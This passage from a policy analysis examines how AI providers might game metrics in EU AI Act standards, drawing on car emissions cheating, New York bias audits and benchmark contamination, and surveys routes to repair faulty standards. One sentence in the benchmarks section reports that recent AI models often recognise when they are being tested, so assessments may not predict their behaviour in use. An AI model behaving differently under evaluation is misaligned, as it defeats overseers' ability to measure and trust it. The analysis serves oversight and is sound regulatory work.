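| Settings | Accept looser matches or use wider bins | The computer vision draft asks testers to state the number of bins, but only in a note |
| Specification | Treat a bias as a wanted feature | Article 10 asks about likely harm, whatever the provider wants |

The choice of metric may be the easiest to exploit. Gornet and Maxwell expect manufacturers to display the fairness measure that makes their system look unbiased and leave out the others. They think a standard could make this worse by giving more authority to every measure it lists. Suppose a tool has a 30% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests. If the provider can choose which result to report after seeing them all, it has an 83% chance of having at least one pass to report. The advantage would be smaller with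 real fairness metrics because they overlap. Article 9 also requires providers to choose their metrics before testing, but a provider can run informal trials before it writes the official test plan, and an assessor may never hear of them.

Even a measure that covers every group can hide a high error rate in one of them. Gornet and Maxwell discuss a study of face recognition by NIST, the American standards institute, which presents several ways to summarise error rates across groups, one of which uses the average. If a system errs in 1% of cases for four equally large groups and in 16% for a fifth, its average is 4%, the same as for a system with 4% in every group. Comparing the worst group with the best would reveal the difference, but that measure is unstable. If the best group has one error in 1,000 tests and the worst has four, the ratio is 4, and one more error in the best group halves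 it. A provider that wanted to hide the fifth group's error rate could therefore give a respectable statistical reason for choosing the average.

The draft bias standard refers to bias that the provider and deployer do not want, so a firm could also avoid measuring a gap by specifying the criterion that causes it. One safeguard is that the draft, as summarised in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, includes bias in any data used to assess a system. The provider would therefore have to look for skew in its test set.

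### Reasons to expect less gaming

All of this is a prediction, because no provider has yet had a cited accuracy metric to game.

The drafts contain few numerical pass marks, so providers may also have little to aim at. A provider that sets its own threshold doesn't need to game a test, because it can choose 75% instead of 85%. That is a problem of leniency, not the one Goodhart's law describes. But thresholds that providers choose themselves could still become targets. If most recruitment tools on the market declare a recall of 85%, customers and authorities may begin to treat 85% as the pass mark, even though no standard sets it.

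As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stress, providers remain fully responsible for meeting the essential requirements, so an authority can still find that a system with a good score is not accurate enough. In the terms of the multitask model, an inspection is a second measurement that can cover qualities the score leaves out.

How much this deters gaming depends on how often authorities check. If a provider expects a 1% chance of the ordinary maximum fine of €15 million, the expected cost is €150,000. Retraining a model or collecting better data could easily cost more. The provider may worry more about losing customers and access to the market, but those losses also occur only if somebody discovers the problem.

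Risk management and monitoring after sale could reveal that a provider has gamed a metric. Article 9 requires providers to look for foreseeable risks, whether or not a metric captures them, and providers must also track how their systems perform in use. Monitoring works well when errors come to light by themselves, which makes it a much better answer to gaming in medicine than in recruitment. A missed melanoma usually leads to a later diagnosis, so a hospital can compare a declared recall of 90% with what happened to its patients. When a recruitment tool rejects a suitable applicant, that person takes a job elsewhere or stays unemployed, and the employer doesn't learn of the error.

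A flawed target can be better than none. The provider that picked the best of 100 versions overestimated its tool, but it still chose one about 3.5 points better than average. Gornet and Maxwell point out that common measures also give authorities a uniform method of assessment and companies a reason to compete on fairness. The risk of gaming is a good reason not to treat any single score as proof of compliance, but it does little to weaken the case for measuring accuracy and bias.

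### From gaming scores to gaming documents

Providers can still game standards that prescribe procedures instead of scores. An assessor who checks a procedure usually checks its records, which are also a proxy, in this case for the care that the provider was supposed to take.

Manheim and Garrabrant's third mechanism, the shared cause, applies here. Before the law requires risk management files, a thorough file is fairly good evidence of a careful company, because careful companies are the ones that write them. Once every provider needs a file, a careless provider can buy a template or have a language model write the text. Thorough files become common, so an assessor learns less from them. Writing the file can also take time away from testing, as when a small company spends its last two weeks before launch on it.

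Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see a related danger that, if the Act's accuracy duty proves hard to apply, providers may fall back on the usual evaluations in machine learning research, which compare models with one another. Such comparisons can be extensive without showing whether a system is good enough for its intended purpose.

Documents can commit a provider to something in a way that scores cannot, but whether they do depends on what the standard makes the provider write. The statement "We chose recall because missed cases are serious" is true of almost any melanoma detector, and no inspector could disprove it. A provider could instead write that it accepts at most 24 missed melanomas per 100,000 people, and that this requires a recall of 88% if 200 of them have the disease. It could add that it fixed this threshold on 3 March and that the detector found 360 of 400 melanomas in April.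 An inspector can check the dates, repeat the count and compare the result with the cancers that hospitals find later. A provider could still lie about any of these, but unlike with a vague file, it would have to make a false statement that others could discover.

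## What happened where law fixed a test

There is no cited metric for accuracy, robustness or bias yet, so nobody can observe how AI providers respond to one. Other fields have used official tests for decades, and researchers have compared the results with what happened outside the tests.

### Fuel ratings before and after they mattered

The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) was a laboratory test for cars. A professional driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers while instruments measured the exhaust. For about a decade, the fuel and CO2 figures served mainly to inform buyers. In 2007, the EU announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, which it phased in from 2012 to 2015. Several countries began to base car taxes on the same figures.

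*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares laboratory fuel-consumption ratings with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers bought over twelve years. The gap between rated and actual consumption was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007. It then grew quickly, averaging more than 50% for 2014 models. The paper estimates that about 65% of the measured improvement since the policy began was false.

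This is unusually good evidence for Goodhart's law because the laboratory test was the same in both periods, but the reward for a low figure had changed. Most of the drivers had company cars, and their employers paid for the fuel, so they had little reason to drive economically. This could make the gap larger, but it doesn't readily explain why the gap started to grow when it did.

Much of the gaming was probably legal. *From Laboratory to Road* (Mock, Tietge and colleagues, 2014) points out that the NEDC was not designed to measure average fuel consumption, and that manufacturers seemed to be using flexibilities the rules permitted. Reynaert and Sallee describe some of these: manufacturers removed optional equipment and side mirrors from the test car, taped over its seams and over-inflated its tyres. They could also calibrate an engine for the exact speeds in the test. Outside laboratories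 ran the tests, but the manufacturers paid them. The equivalent American rules were much more explicit about the test car and the procedure.

Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, finds that, by the official ratings, fuel-saving technology advanced twice as fast after the limit was announced, and that 30% of the extra progress appeared on the road. He attributes the other 70% to gaming, although some of it could come from technology that really does work better in a laboratory than in traffic. He estimates that the limit still cut actual emissions by 5%, against a target of 18%.

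In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers came out ahead even when the ratings misled them, because gaming kept cars cheaper and this outweighed the loss from choosing the wrong car. The damage was to the climate. An employer buying a recruitment tool could be in a similar position, since a low price benefits the employer while an inflated recall figure mostly harms applicants, so the employer's own interest is a weak check on the provider.

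### Volkswagen

Volkswagen broke the rules outright with software that, according to Automotive Fleet, detected whether a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and, if so, switched to a mode that met the US limits. The rest of the time, the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, sometimes more than 40 times the US standard. Such software is a "defeat device", which EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* defines as one that bypasses or disables a required part of the emission controls.

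Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Texas Public Radio (2017) puts the worldwide figure at about 11 million and reports a separate US settlement of $14.7 billion.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Repeating the official test more carefully would not have exposed the software, because the cars did well under test conditions.

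More than one company's diesel cars had high NOx emissions. A text from Greens/EFA, a political group in the European Parliament, cites an October 2014 analysis in which diesel cars on the road emitted on average about seven times the EU's Euro 6 limit. That average shows that a legal limit checked in a laboratory had failed to control emissions on the road, though it doesn't show that other manufacturers used defeat devices.

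The EU responded with an on-road NOx test called Real Driving Emissions. The European Court of Auditors noted in 2019 that all member states now had to test cars in real driving, and that interested third parties could also run emissions tests. According to Agence Europe, the Commission set a temporary on-road limit of 168 mg/km instead of the 128 mg/km first proposed. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 mg/km. The auditors also saw a risk that manufacturers would adapt their cars to the new test.

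### The gap under the new laboratory cycle

For CO2, the EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a more realistic laboratory test phased in from September 2017. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) measured the gap between official and real-world values using fuel records that German drivers entered on a website and readings from the fuel meters that new cars have had to carry since 2021.

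| Year of registration | Official test | Source of road data | Road emissions above official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | German drivers | 4% |
| 2016 | NEDC | German drivers | about 37% |
| 2018 | NEDC | German drivers | 30% |
| 2018 | WLTP | German drivers | about 8% |
| 2023 | WLTP | German drivers | 12% |
| 2023 | WLTP | On-board meters | 19% |

These figures exclude plug-in hybrids. The two results for 2018 show how much the better test narrowed the gap at once. The gap then began to grow again, though more slowly. Among the German drivers it rose by roughly 0.8 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2023, compared with 2.2 points a year under the NEDC, and it seemed to level off in 2024. The meters probably show a larger gap because they cover more company cars.

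The gap varied between manufacturers, so buyers could not correct for it by adding the average 19% to every official figure. Over 2021 to 2023 it was about 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. Two cars with an official figure of 120 g/km could emit about 131 and 151 g/km. The declared accuracy of two AI systems could mislead a hospital in the same way if one provider had tuned its system to the test more than the other.

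The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or an engine. Their official emissions figure depends on a "utility factor", the share of driving that the rules assume will be electric, but drivers charge their cars much less than the rules assume. Díaz and colleagues found that road emissions exceeded the official figure by 265% for cars registered in 2021 and by 401% for those registered in 2023.

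In September 2026 the European Environment Agency (2026) published data for cars registered in 2024. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the clean transport campaign group T&E, gives the average CO2 emissions of the plug-in hybrids among them as 145 g/km on the road and 24 g/km in the test. Conventional cars emitted 169 g/km on the road, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less.

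The laboratory engineers may have measured everything correctly, because the error comes from an assumption about people. AI tests could contain similar assumptions. Suppose the invented recruitment tool wrongly rejects 20 of 100 suitable applicants, and its provider assumes that recruiters will review every rejection and reinstate three quarters of these people, leaving five wrongly rejected. If busy recruiters review only one rejection in five and correct the same share of the mistakes they see, they reinstate three people and leave 17 wrongly rejected. The provider could discover this by studying recruiters at work, but not by improving the test set.

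The EU corrected the utility factor in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027. By June 2026, a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending future corrections, according to newmobility.news (2026). T&E reported in September that carmakers wanted the EU to cancel the 2027 update. The error was well known by then, but correcting it would make compliance more expensive for companies that had planned around the old formula.

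The on-board fuel meters are the most promising part of the reform. The European Commission uses them to check whether official values still represent driving on the road, and it must assess whether it could adjust manufacturers' results if the gap between the two grows. Later diagnoses could provide a similar check on a melanoma detector, but recruitment has no equivalent.

### The four-fifths rule and New York's bias audits

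In 1978, US federal agencies issued guidelines with a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. If a group's selection rate was less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies would generally regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio of the two rates, now often called the impact ratio, is a version of demographic parity.

The rule is easy to apply but crude. Selection rates of 4% and 3% fail because their ratio is 0.75, although they differ by only one percentage point. Rates of 60% and 48% are 12 points apart but pass, with a ratio of exactly 0.80. The guidelines allowed agencies to consider more than the ratio, such as whether a difference was statistically significant.

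Some companies nevertheless designed their software to meet the four-fifths rule, which was meant to help investigators decide where to look. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) examined what 18 vendors of hiring assessments disclosed about their methods. Some vendors referred to the rule when they explained how they tested or adjusted their models.

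New York City then required a similar calculation. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 may keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

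The choice of calculation also affects the result. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants above a high cut-off, which 10% of men and 7% of women reach. The ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.70. If equal numbers of men and women apply, and the scores of both sexes follow bell curves of the same width, the ratio at the median is about 0.86, so an auditor who followed the rules exactly would miss most of the disadvantage.

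For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

Neither result is easy to interpret. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking it. An outsider can't tell which, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty. The high ratios could mean that the tools treat groups fairly, but employers with poor results also had good reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

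The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had relied largely on complaints and received only two in two years. The low number is unsurprising because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and most of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

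The AI Act is harder to avoid than New York's law, because providers must document any claim that an Annex III system is exempt. Its fines are also much larger than New York's $500 to $1,500 per violation. But the provider still makes the initial judgement, and European authorities will have the same difficulty finding undeclared systems.

### Passing a fairness test by luck

A provider can also pass a test that isn't rigged with a tool that is biased. In "D-hacking", Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) name this problem after "p-hacking", in which scientists try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. Developers often train many versions of a model and choose the one with the best fairness score. Such scores can be unstable, so the chosen version may have done well only on the sample tested. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

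Suppose every version of a recruitment tool has true selection rates of 40% for one group and 30% for another, a ratio of 0.75. In a test with 500 people from each group, each version has about a 23% chance of scoring above 0.80. If the provider trains ten versions and their results vary independently, the chance that at least one scores above 0.80 is about 93%. The results of real versions tested on the same people would not vary independently, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 23%.

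This is selection on noise. In the example, a second test on new people would expose it about three times out of four. Black, Gillis and Hall want regulation to specify methods that make fairness results robust, not just call for measurement. An assessor who sees only the final result cannot tell whether it came from the first version or the tenth, so a standard could usefully require providers to report how many versions they tested.

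### AI benchmarks

A high rank on public benchmarks attracts customers and investors, though no law makes AI companies compete on them. On Chatbot Arena, a widely watched leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes determine the ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

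If the scores of 27 equally good versions varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also estimated that training on data from the arena could greatly improve results on similar questions. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of that data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received less than a third between them. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

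Companies can also improve their results by choosing which version to submit. A version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second in April 2025, while the publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd, TechCrunch reported. Carmakers had similarly stripped and taped the cars they submitted for testing. The AI Act should make this harder because the technical documentation has to describe the system the provider sells, but an assessor would still have to check that the tested version matches the product.

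Unlike a car, an AI model can reproduce test answers that appeared in its training data without having the skill that the test is meant to measure. Researchers call this contamination. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) studied a benchmark of real programming faults. They gave models the description of each fault, but not the program, and asked which file contained it. Models named the right file in up to 76% of cases from the benchmark, but in at most 53% of cases from software projects outside the benchmark. Some of the difference could be due to the projects' fame, since famous projects appear more often in training data.

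OpenAI stopped reporting results on the same benchmark in February 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce parts of the original solutions or task descriptions and that many of the remaining tasks rejected correct answers. Any later improvement in a company's score might have come from its model memorizing more of the test.

Some benchmarks remain useful despite contamination. Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new questions to match a well-known set. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, but many of the strongest did almost as well as on the old ones. These models' skill was largely real, even though the old questions had been public for years.

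Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Their behaviour in an assessment may therefore not reliably predict their behaviour in use.

A European standard could publish its formulas while an independent laboratory kept the test data secret and replaced it regularly. This would be more practical for melanoma photographs than for recruitment, where reliable labels are hard to get.

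### Why crash tests worked better

Crash tests are also fixed and public, and manufacturers design cars to pass them. In the United States, the law sets a minimum, while the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, publishes ratings from harder tests. In one, 40% of the car's front hits a barrier at 64 km/h. The institute found that drivers of cars rated "good" in this test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". For its side-impact test, the figure was 70% when the car was hit on the driver's side. Good cars may differ from poor ones in other ways, but it is hard to attribute effects this large entirely to those differences.

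Part of the explanation is physical. The easiest way to protect a dummy in a severe collision is to build a stronger passenger compartment and better restraints, which also protect people in many other collisions. Over-inflating the tyres improves a fuel test result but doesn't help the buyer, whose car comes with tyres at normal pressure. The institute also usually buys its cars from dealers, so manufacturers have less opportunity to prepare one specially for the test.

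Manufacturers still tuned some cars to the test. In 2012 the institute introduced a crash test in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars in response, but some strengthened only the driver's side. When the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side results, only one would have earned a good rating. The institute began rating the passenger side in 2017. Later it added a second dummy behind the driver, because protection in the back had not kept up with protection in the front. Only two of the first 15 small SUVs tested this way earned a good rating.

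The institute could compare its ratings with road deaths, so it could see that a test was useful and what it left out. It could change the test without manufacturers' agreement. A harmonised standard that gives legal effect to a metric is harder to change, and losing the presumption of conformity has more serious consequences for a company than losing a good rating.

Among high-risk AI systems, melanoma detectors come closest to meeting these conditions, because an outsider could test the product as sold and check its score against medical results. A provider that raised recall on varied, unfamiliar photographs would probably have built a better detector. A higher impact ratio for a recruitment tool is much less informative, because the provider could raise the ratio either by finding suitable applicants the tool had overlooked or by recommending more unsuitable ones.

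### Cheating, tuning and avoidance

Cheating means breaking the rules of the test or deceiving the people who run it, as Volkswagen did. Heavy penalties can deter it if somebody also measures the product outside the official test. A standard on accuracy can help by making results reproducible, but an AI provider that secretly trained on the test data would also get a reproducible score, and an authority would need fresh data to detect the cheating.

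Tuning stays within the rules. The carmakers that taped over seams exploited what the procedure allowed, and a developer that picks whichever of ten models scored best by luck may believe it has done good work. Penalties do little to stop tuning, because there may be no offence to punish. Tighter procedures help, as the drop from 30% to 8% for cars registered in 2018 shows, but they need regular checks against results in use. Tuning can even be welcome if, as with crash tests, the cheapest way to score well is to improve the product.

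Fresh test data and a better formula do not prevent avoidance. An employer in New York publishes no ratio if it decides that its hiring tool only supports human judgement. A European provider could similarly describe its recruitment tool as one that merely sorts documents and claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. To catch this, an authority would have to ask employers what software they use, because the tool would not be among the systems that providers have declared high-risk.

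## How a standard can be changed when its metrics fail

Suppose the Commission has cited a robustness standard that covers only two perturbations, and providers of melanoma detectors pass it with the filters described earlier, which remove only blur and one type of random noise. CEN and CENELEC control the text of the standard and the Commission controls its legal effect, so a full repair needs all three organisations.

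EU law and the standards bodies' own rules provide five routes:

| Route | Trigger | Who can start it | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment or new edition | A clause needs changing | JTC 21, often at the urging of a national member or the Commission | About a year from enquiry to citation, plus drafting |
| Periodic review | At most five years since publication or the last review | CEN and CENELEC | Up to five years' wait, then as for a new edition |
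| Formal objection | The standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover | A member state or the European Parliament | No deadline; over 13 months in the example below |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the citation | Usually a formal objection | The Commission, after consulting member states | Part of the objection procedure |
| Common specifications | No citation covers the requirement and none is likely soon | The Commission | No deadline |

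### New editions and periodic reviews

JTC 21 usually fixes a faulty clause by drafting either an amendment, which leaves the rest of the standard unchanged, or a new edition. Either text normally goes through enquiry and a vote. The Commission then has to assess and cite it, because a citation refers to a dated edition.

EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. Suppose JTC 21 learned of the filters on 1 January 2029 and needed six months to draft a better test. If the remaining steps again took 349 days, the Commission would cite the new text in mid-June 2030. Drafting could easily take longer, since the Commission puts the average time for developing a standard at six years, according to EUbusiness.

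AI developers work much faster than standards bodies. By mid-December 2025, six weeks into the enquiry on EN 18286, OpenAI had released two new versions of its main model, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A recruitment tool built on such a model could change several times before the standard changed once. The formula for recall will suit next year's detector as well as this year's, but lists of perturbations and sets of test questions go out of date quickly. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Slow revision therefore matters most for these lists and test sets, which are also the easiest parts of a standard to game.

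CEN and CENELEC review each standard at least every five years, even if nobody has asked for a change, and then confirm, revise or withdraw it. A committee can confirm a standard without studying how products perform in use. The standard for filtering face masks, EN 149, dates from 2001. CEN amended it in 2009, and that version was still in place when a formal objection was raised against it in November 2023.

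A new edition also needs a legal basis, because a harmonised standard must respond to a request from the European Commission. The current request for AI standards expires on 28 February 2027, so later editions will probably need another one. The Commission did not require published standards to be revised. It wanted public authorities to take part in the drafting from the start, partly to avoid later objections and changes. This should catch some weak tests, but nobody can foresee every filter a provider might add.

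### Formal objections, restrictions and withdrawals

Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, lets a member state or the European Parliament object to a harmonised standard by sending the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission consults a committee of member state representatives or other experts, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. It can also ask CEN and CENELEC to revise the text. A hospital, a trade union or a rejected job applicant cannot object directly and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

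The European Commission's *Notification system* lists about forty objections since 2013, all to standards for physical products such as toys, lifejackets and lawnmowers. In one of them, Germany argued that EN 14342, a standard for wood flooring, lacked a method for assessing harmful substances that floors can give off. The Commission notified stakeholders on 7 December 2015 and decided on 25 January 2017 to keep the citation with a restriction. Germany wanted stronger action and went to court, where it lost its final appeal in December 2020.

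That objection resembles the complaint about the filters, since both concern a test that leaves something out. This is discouraging because the Commission took more than 13 months to restrict the citation in the filter case, not counting the time needed to write the missing method. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), a summary of the Commission's evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, describes the objection process as lengthy, complex and inefficient.

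A restriction can be precise. The Commission can also attach one when it first cites a standard. In January 2025, it cited the EN 18031 series on the cybersecurity of radio equipment but denied the presumption of conformity to devices that let users do without a password. For the melanoma detectors, it could exclude the clause with the two perturbations and leave the general requirements in place. Providers would then know that passing the old test no longer gave them the presumption, but they would not know which test would. Withdrawing the whole citation would also remove the presumption for clauses that nobody had gamed.

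### Common specifications

*Article 41* allows the Commission to fill such a gap itself only if two conditions are met. First, its request to the standards bodies must have failed: none of them accepted it, the standards were late, they do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, or they do not comply with the request. Second, there must be no cited standard that covers the requirements, and no such citation likely within a reasonable period. The standards on accuracy, robustness and bias missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, so all three meet the first condition.

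The second condition makes Article 41 a poor remedy for gaming. A cited standard on robustness appears to block common specifications on the same requirement, even if every provider has learned to pass its test. The Commission would first have to restrict or withdraw the citation. Even then, it might have to wait if JTC 21 was close to finishing a new edition.

Before drafting common specifications, the Commission must inform a committee of member states that the conditions for them are met. It must also consult the Act's advisory forum and put the text to a committee vote. Following the specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A provider that uses another method must justify it as at least equivalent.

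Common specifications should be easier to correct than a standard. If a member state reports a flaw, the Commission can amend its own act without a CEN enquiry. But once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement, it must repeal the common specifications. A weaker standard could therefore replace a stronger specification unless the Commission refused to cite it.

*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), accepts common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases. It objects that the rules do not settle who will draft the specifications or how open the process will be. The criticism is fair, although drafting by JTC 21 also has problems with openness.

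The brief also describes an obstacle to borrowing from international standards. Nobody had submitted a harmonised standard based on ISO or IEC texts to the Commission for citation since the EU's Court of Justice ruled on public access to standards in March 2024, and litigation over copyright was continuing. If SC 42 published a better robustness test, JTC 21 might have to write its own version instead of copying it.

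### When one edition replaces another

The old edition of a standard continues to give a presumption of conformity until the Commission withdraws its reference from the Official Journal, even if CEN has published a new edition and no longer sells the old one. Under other product laws, the Commission often keeps both references for a transition period of a year or more, during which manufacturers can rely on either edition.

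In the example above, a one-year transition would let providers use the old robustness test until June 2031, almost two and a half years after JTC 21 learned of the filters. A provider that updated its detector every three months would have released nine or ten versions in that time. A shorter transition would protect patients sooner, but a small company might need the time to collect photographs for the new test.

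Withdrawing a reference does not make systems already sold unlawful, because under EU law a product generally has to meet the rules in force when it went on the market. But the Act's essential requirements have applied all along. A provider that learns its detector does not meet them must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, whichever edition of the standard the provider followed. Authorities can also order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

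The position is less clear for software that stays on sale. Product law traditionally applies to each unit separately, so a copy sold after the transition would have no presumption of conformity under the old edition. An online service, however, has no obvious units. The 2026 amendments dealt with a similar difficulty over the Act's start dates by using the first unit of a model as the reference point, but they did not extend that rule to changes of standard. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment in any case, so providers could have a reason to leave a system unchanged even when it needs improvement.

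### How news of gaming could reach the drafters

JTC 21 can repair a gamed metric only if it learns of the problem. The clearest legal route for that information starts with market surveillance, the checks that national authorities carry out on products on sale. For example, an authority might find that a recruitment tool scores well on the standard's test but rejects many suitable applicants. If the provider does not correct the tool, the authority restricts it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The authority must also indicate whether shortcomings in a standard caused the problem.

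Under Article 81 of the AI Act, authorities in other member states then have three months to object to the national measure. If one objects, or if the Commission thinks the measure is contrary to EU law, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the measure is justified. If the measure is justified and the fault lies in the standard, the Commission must apply the procedure in Article 11 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012.

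If a provider corrects its tool when the authority asks, the authority has no reason to restrict the tool, so it does not send the kind of notification that starts the procedure. The flawed clause stays in force for everyone else. The standard may also go unexamined if the provider resists but no authority objects to the national measure. The measure then stands without an evaluation by the Commission, and the Act does not make clear who would examine the standard.

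Other evidence has no formal route to the drafters:

- **Monitoring after sale:** Providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. This could reveal a gap between test and practice, but the provider keeps the data and has no duty to send them to JTC 21. A provider that games the test has the least reason to volunteer them.
- **Serious-incident reports:** Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days, and the authorities inform the Commission. Reports start from a harm, not from a misleading score. A recruitment tool whose recall is ten points lower than declared might never cause an incident that anyone recognises. A death after a missed melanoma would go through the separate rules for medical devices.
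- **Comments from the enquiry:** The 2025 shortcut leaves these comments for the next version of a standard, which CEN-CENELEC promised that JTC 21 would start straight after publication. Since people write the comments before anyone has used the standard, they can point out a weak test but cannot report how providers exploited it.

The standards bodies can still learn of failures informally, since Commission officials observe JTC 21's working groups, and CEN and CENELEC have seats on the Act's advisory forum. But the Act's confidentiality rules protect providers' data, so an official who has read an incident report may be unable to describe it in a meeting of companies' experts. The Commission could publish an anonymised yearly summary of cases where systems performed worse in use than in testing. It could also require JTC 21 to respond to each case, as a condition of the next request. The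 current request calls for a report every three months, but only on progress in writing the standards.

### What the courts can do

Court review is open to more people, but it is slow and cannot produce a better test. In *James Elliott Construction* (case C-613/14), a youth centre in Dublin cracked after being built on crushed stone that contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder's contract required the supplier to provide stone that met an Irish standard based on the European standard EN 13242.

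The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 October 2016, almost two years after the Irish Supreme Court asked for its view. It held that it could interpret cited harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. It also held that, in a contract dispute, the Irish court was not bound by the standard's method for establishing whether the stone complied, or by the presumption that the stone was fit for use. A hospital that had bought one of the filtered detectors could argue on similar grounds that passing the cited test did not settle its claim against the provider.

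The Court did not decide whether it could annul a harmonised standard. The Commission's decision to cite one is easier to challenge, since it is an act of an EU institution. Private parties often struggle to show that such a decision concerns them closely enough to bring a case. Member states do not have to show this, but Germany still lost the case it brought over wood flooring.

### The reform of Regulation 1025/2012

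On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Standardisation Regulation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, says one reason is that the regulation is only partly suited to fast-moving technologies, especially software. The Commission estimates that the average time to write a standard would fall from six years to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

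Four years is still a long time to wait for a new list of perturbations. Two other parts of the proposal could help more, by allowing interim texts to support conformity while a full standard is under way and by letting the Commission make wider use of technical specifications from outside the European standards bodies. A corrected robustness test could then take effect before JTC 21 finished the rest of the new edition. As with the 2025 shortcut, the risk is that a text with legal effect receives less scrutiny.

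Consumer and small-business organisations support the reform's aims but worry about who will have a say. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the European consumer organisation ANEC says that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness. ANEC also wants the Commission to assess standards with a permanent internal team instead of outside consultants, as it does now. Such a team could remember why an earlier metric failed. In December 2026, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, called for stronger representation of small firms.

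The European Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on the proposal, so the existing routes still apply. According to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, the Commission planned to revise the EU's market surveillance regulation in parallel. That revision would be a good place to require authorities to tell the drafters when a standard's test proves misleading.

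### Designing metrics that last or are easy to replace

Drafters can also write standards in ways that make gaming harder or repairs quicker. Each design has costs:

| Design | Legal certainty | Openness | Burden on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics in a faster annex or repository | Unclear status until the Commission cites them | Large companies may supply most entries | Free guidance, but one more text to follow |
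| Several metrics at once | More chances to fail by bad luck | Better, since buyers see more results | More tests and more data |
| Undisclosed or rotating test sets | Results are harder to predict | Outsiders cannot check the labels | Fees, but no need to build a test set |
| Field checks | A result can change after sale | Good if authorities publish results; privacy sets limits | Following up cases costs money |
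| Expiry dates | The presumption can lapse before a replacement exists | A regular chance to comment | Repeated assessments |

Metrics could be updated faster if they were kept in an annex or repository. Tamponi and colleagues propose a repository that the European standards bodies would maintain alongside stable general standards. It would link each method to the risks it addresses and to its limitations. Providers could share experience and propose new tests, but these contributions would be only informative until an official update.

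That last condition prevents a provider from adding an easy test and claiming legal protection for passing it, but it also means the repository would not speed up the step that gives a metric legal effect. The Commission could cite the repository's contents as they change, but it would then be granting a presumption of conformity to tests it had not assessed. Putting the list of perturbations in a separate part of the standard, with its own number and citation, would be a more modest solution. JTC 21 could then replace the list without reopening the provider's general duties, though the new list would still need an enquiry and a citation.

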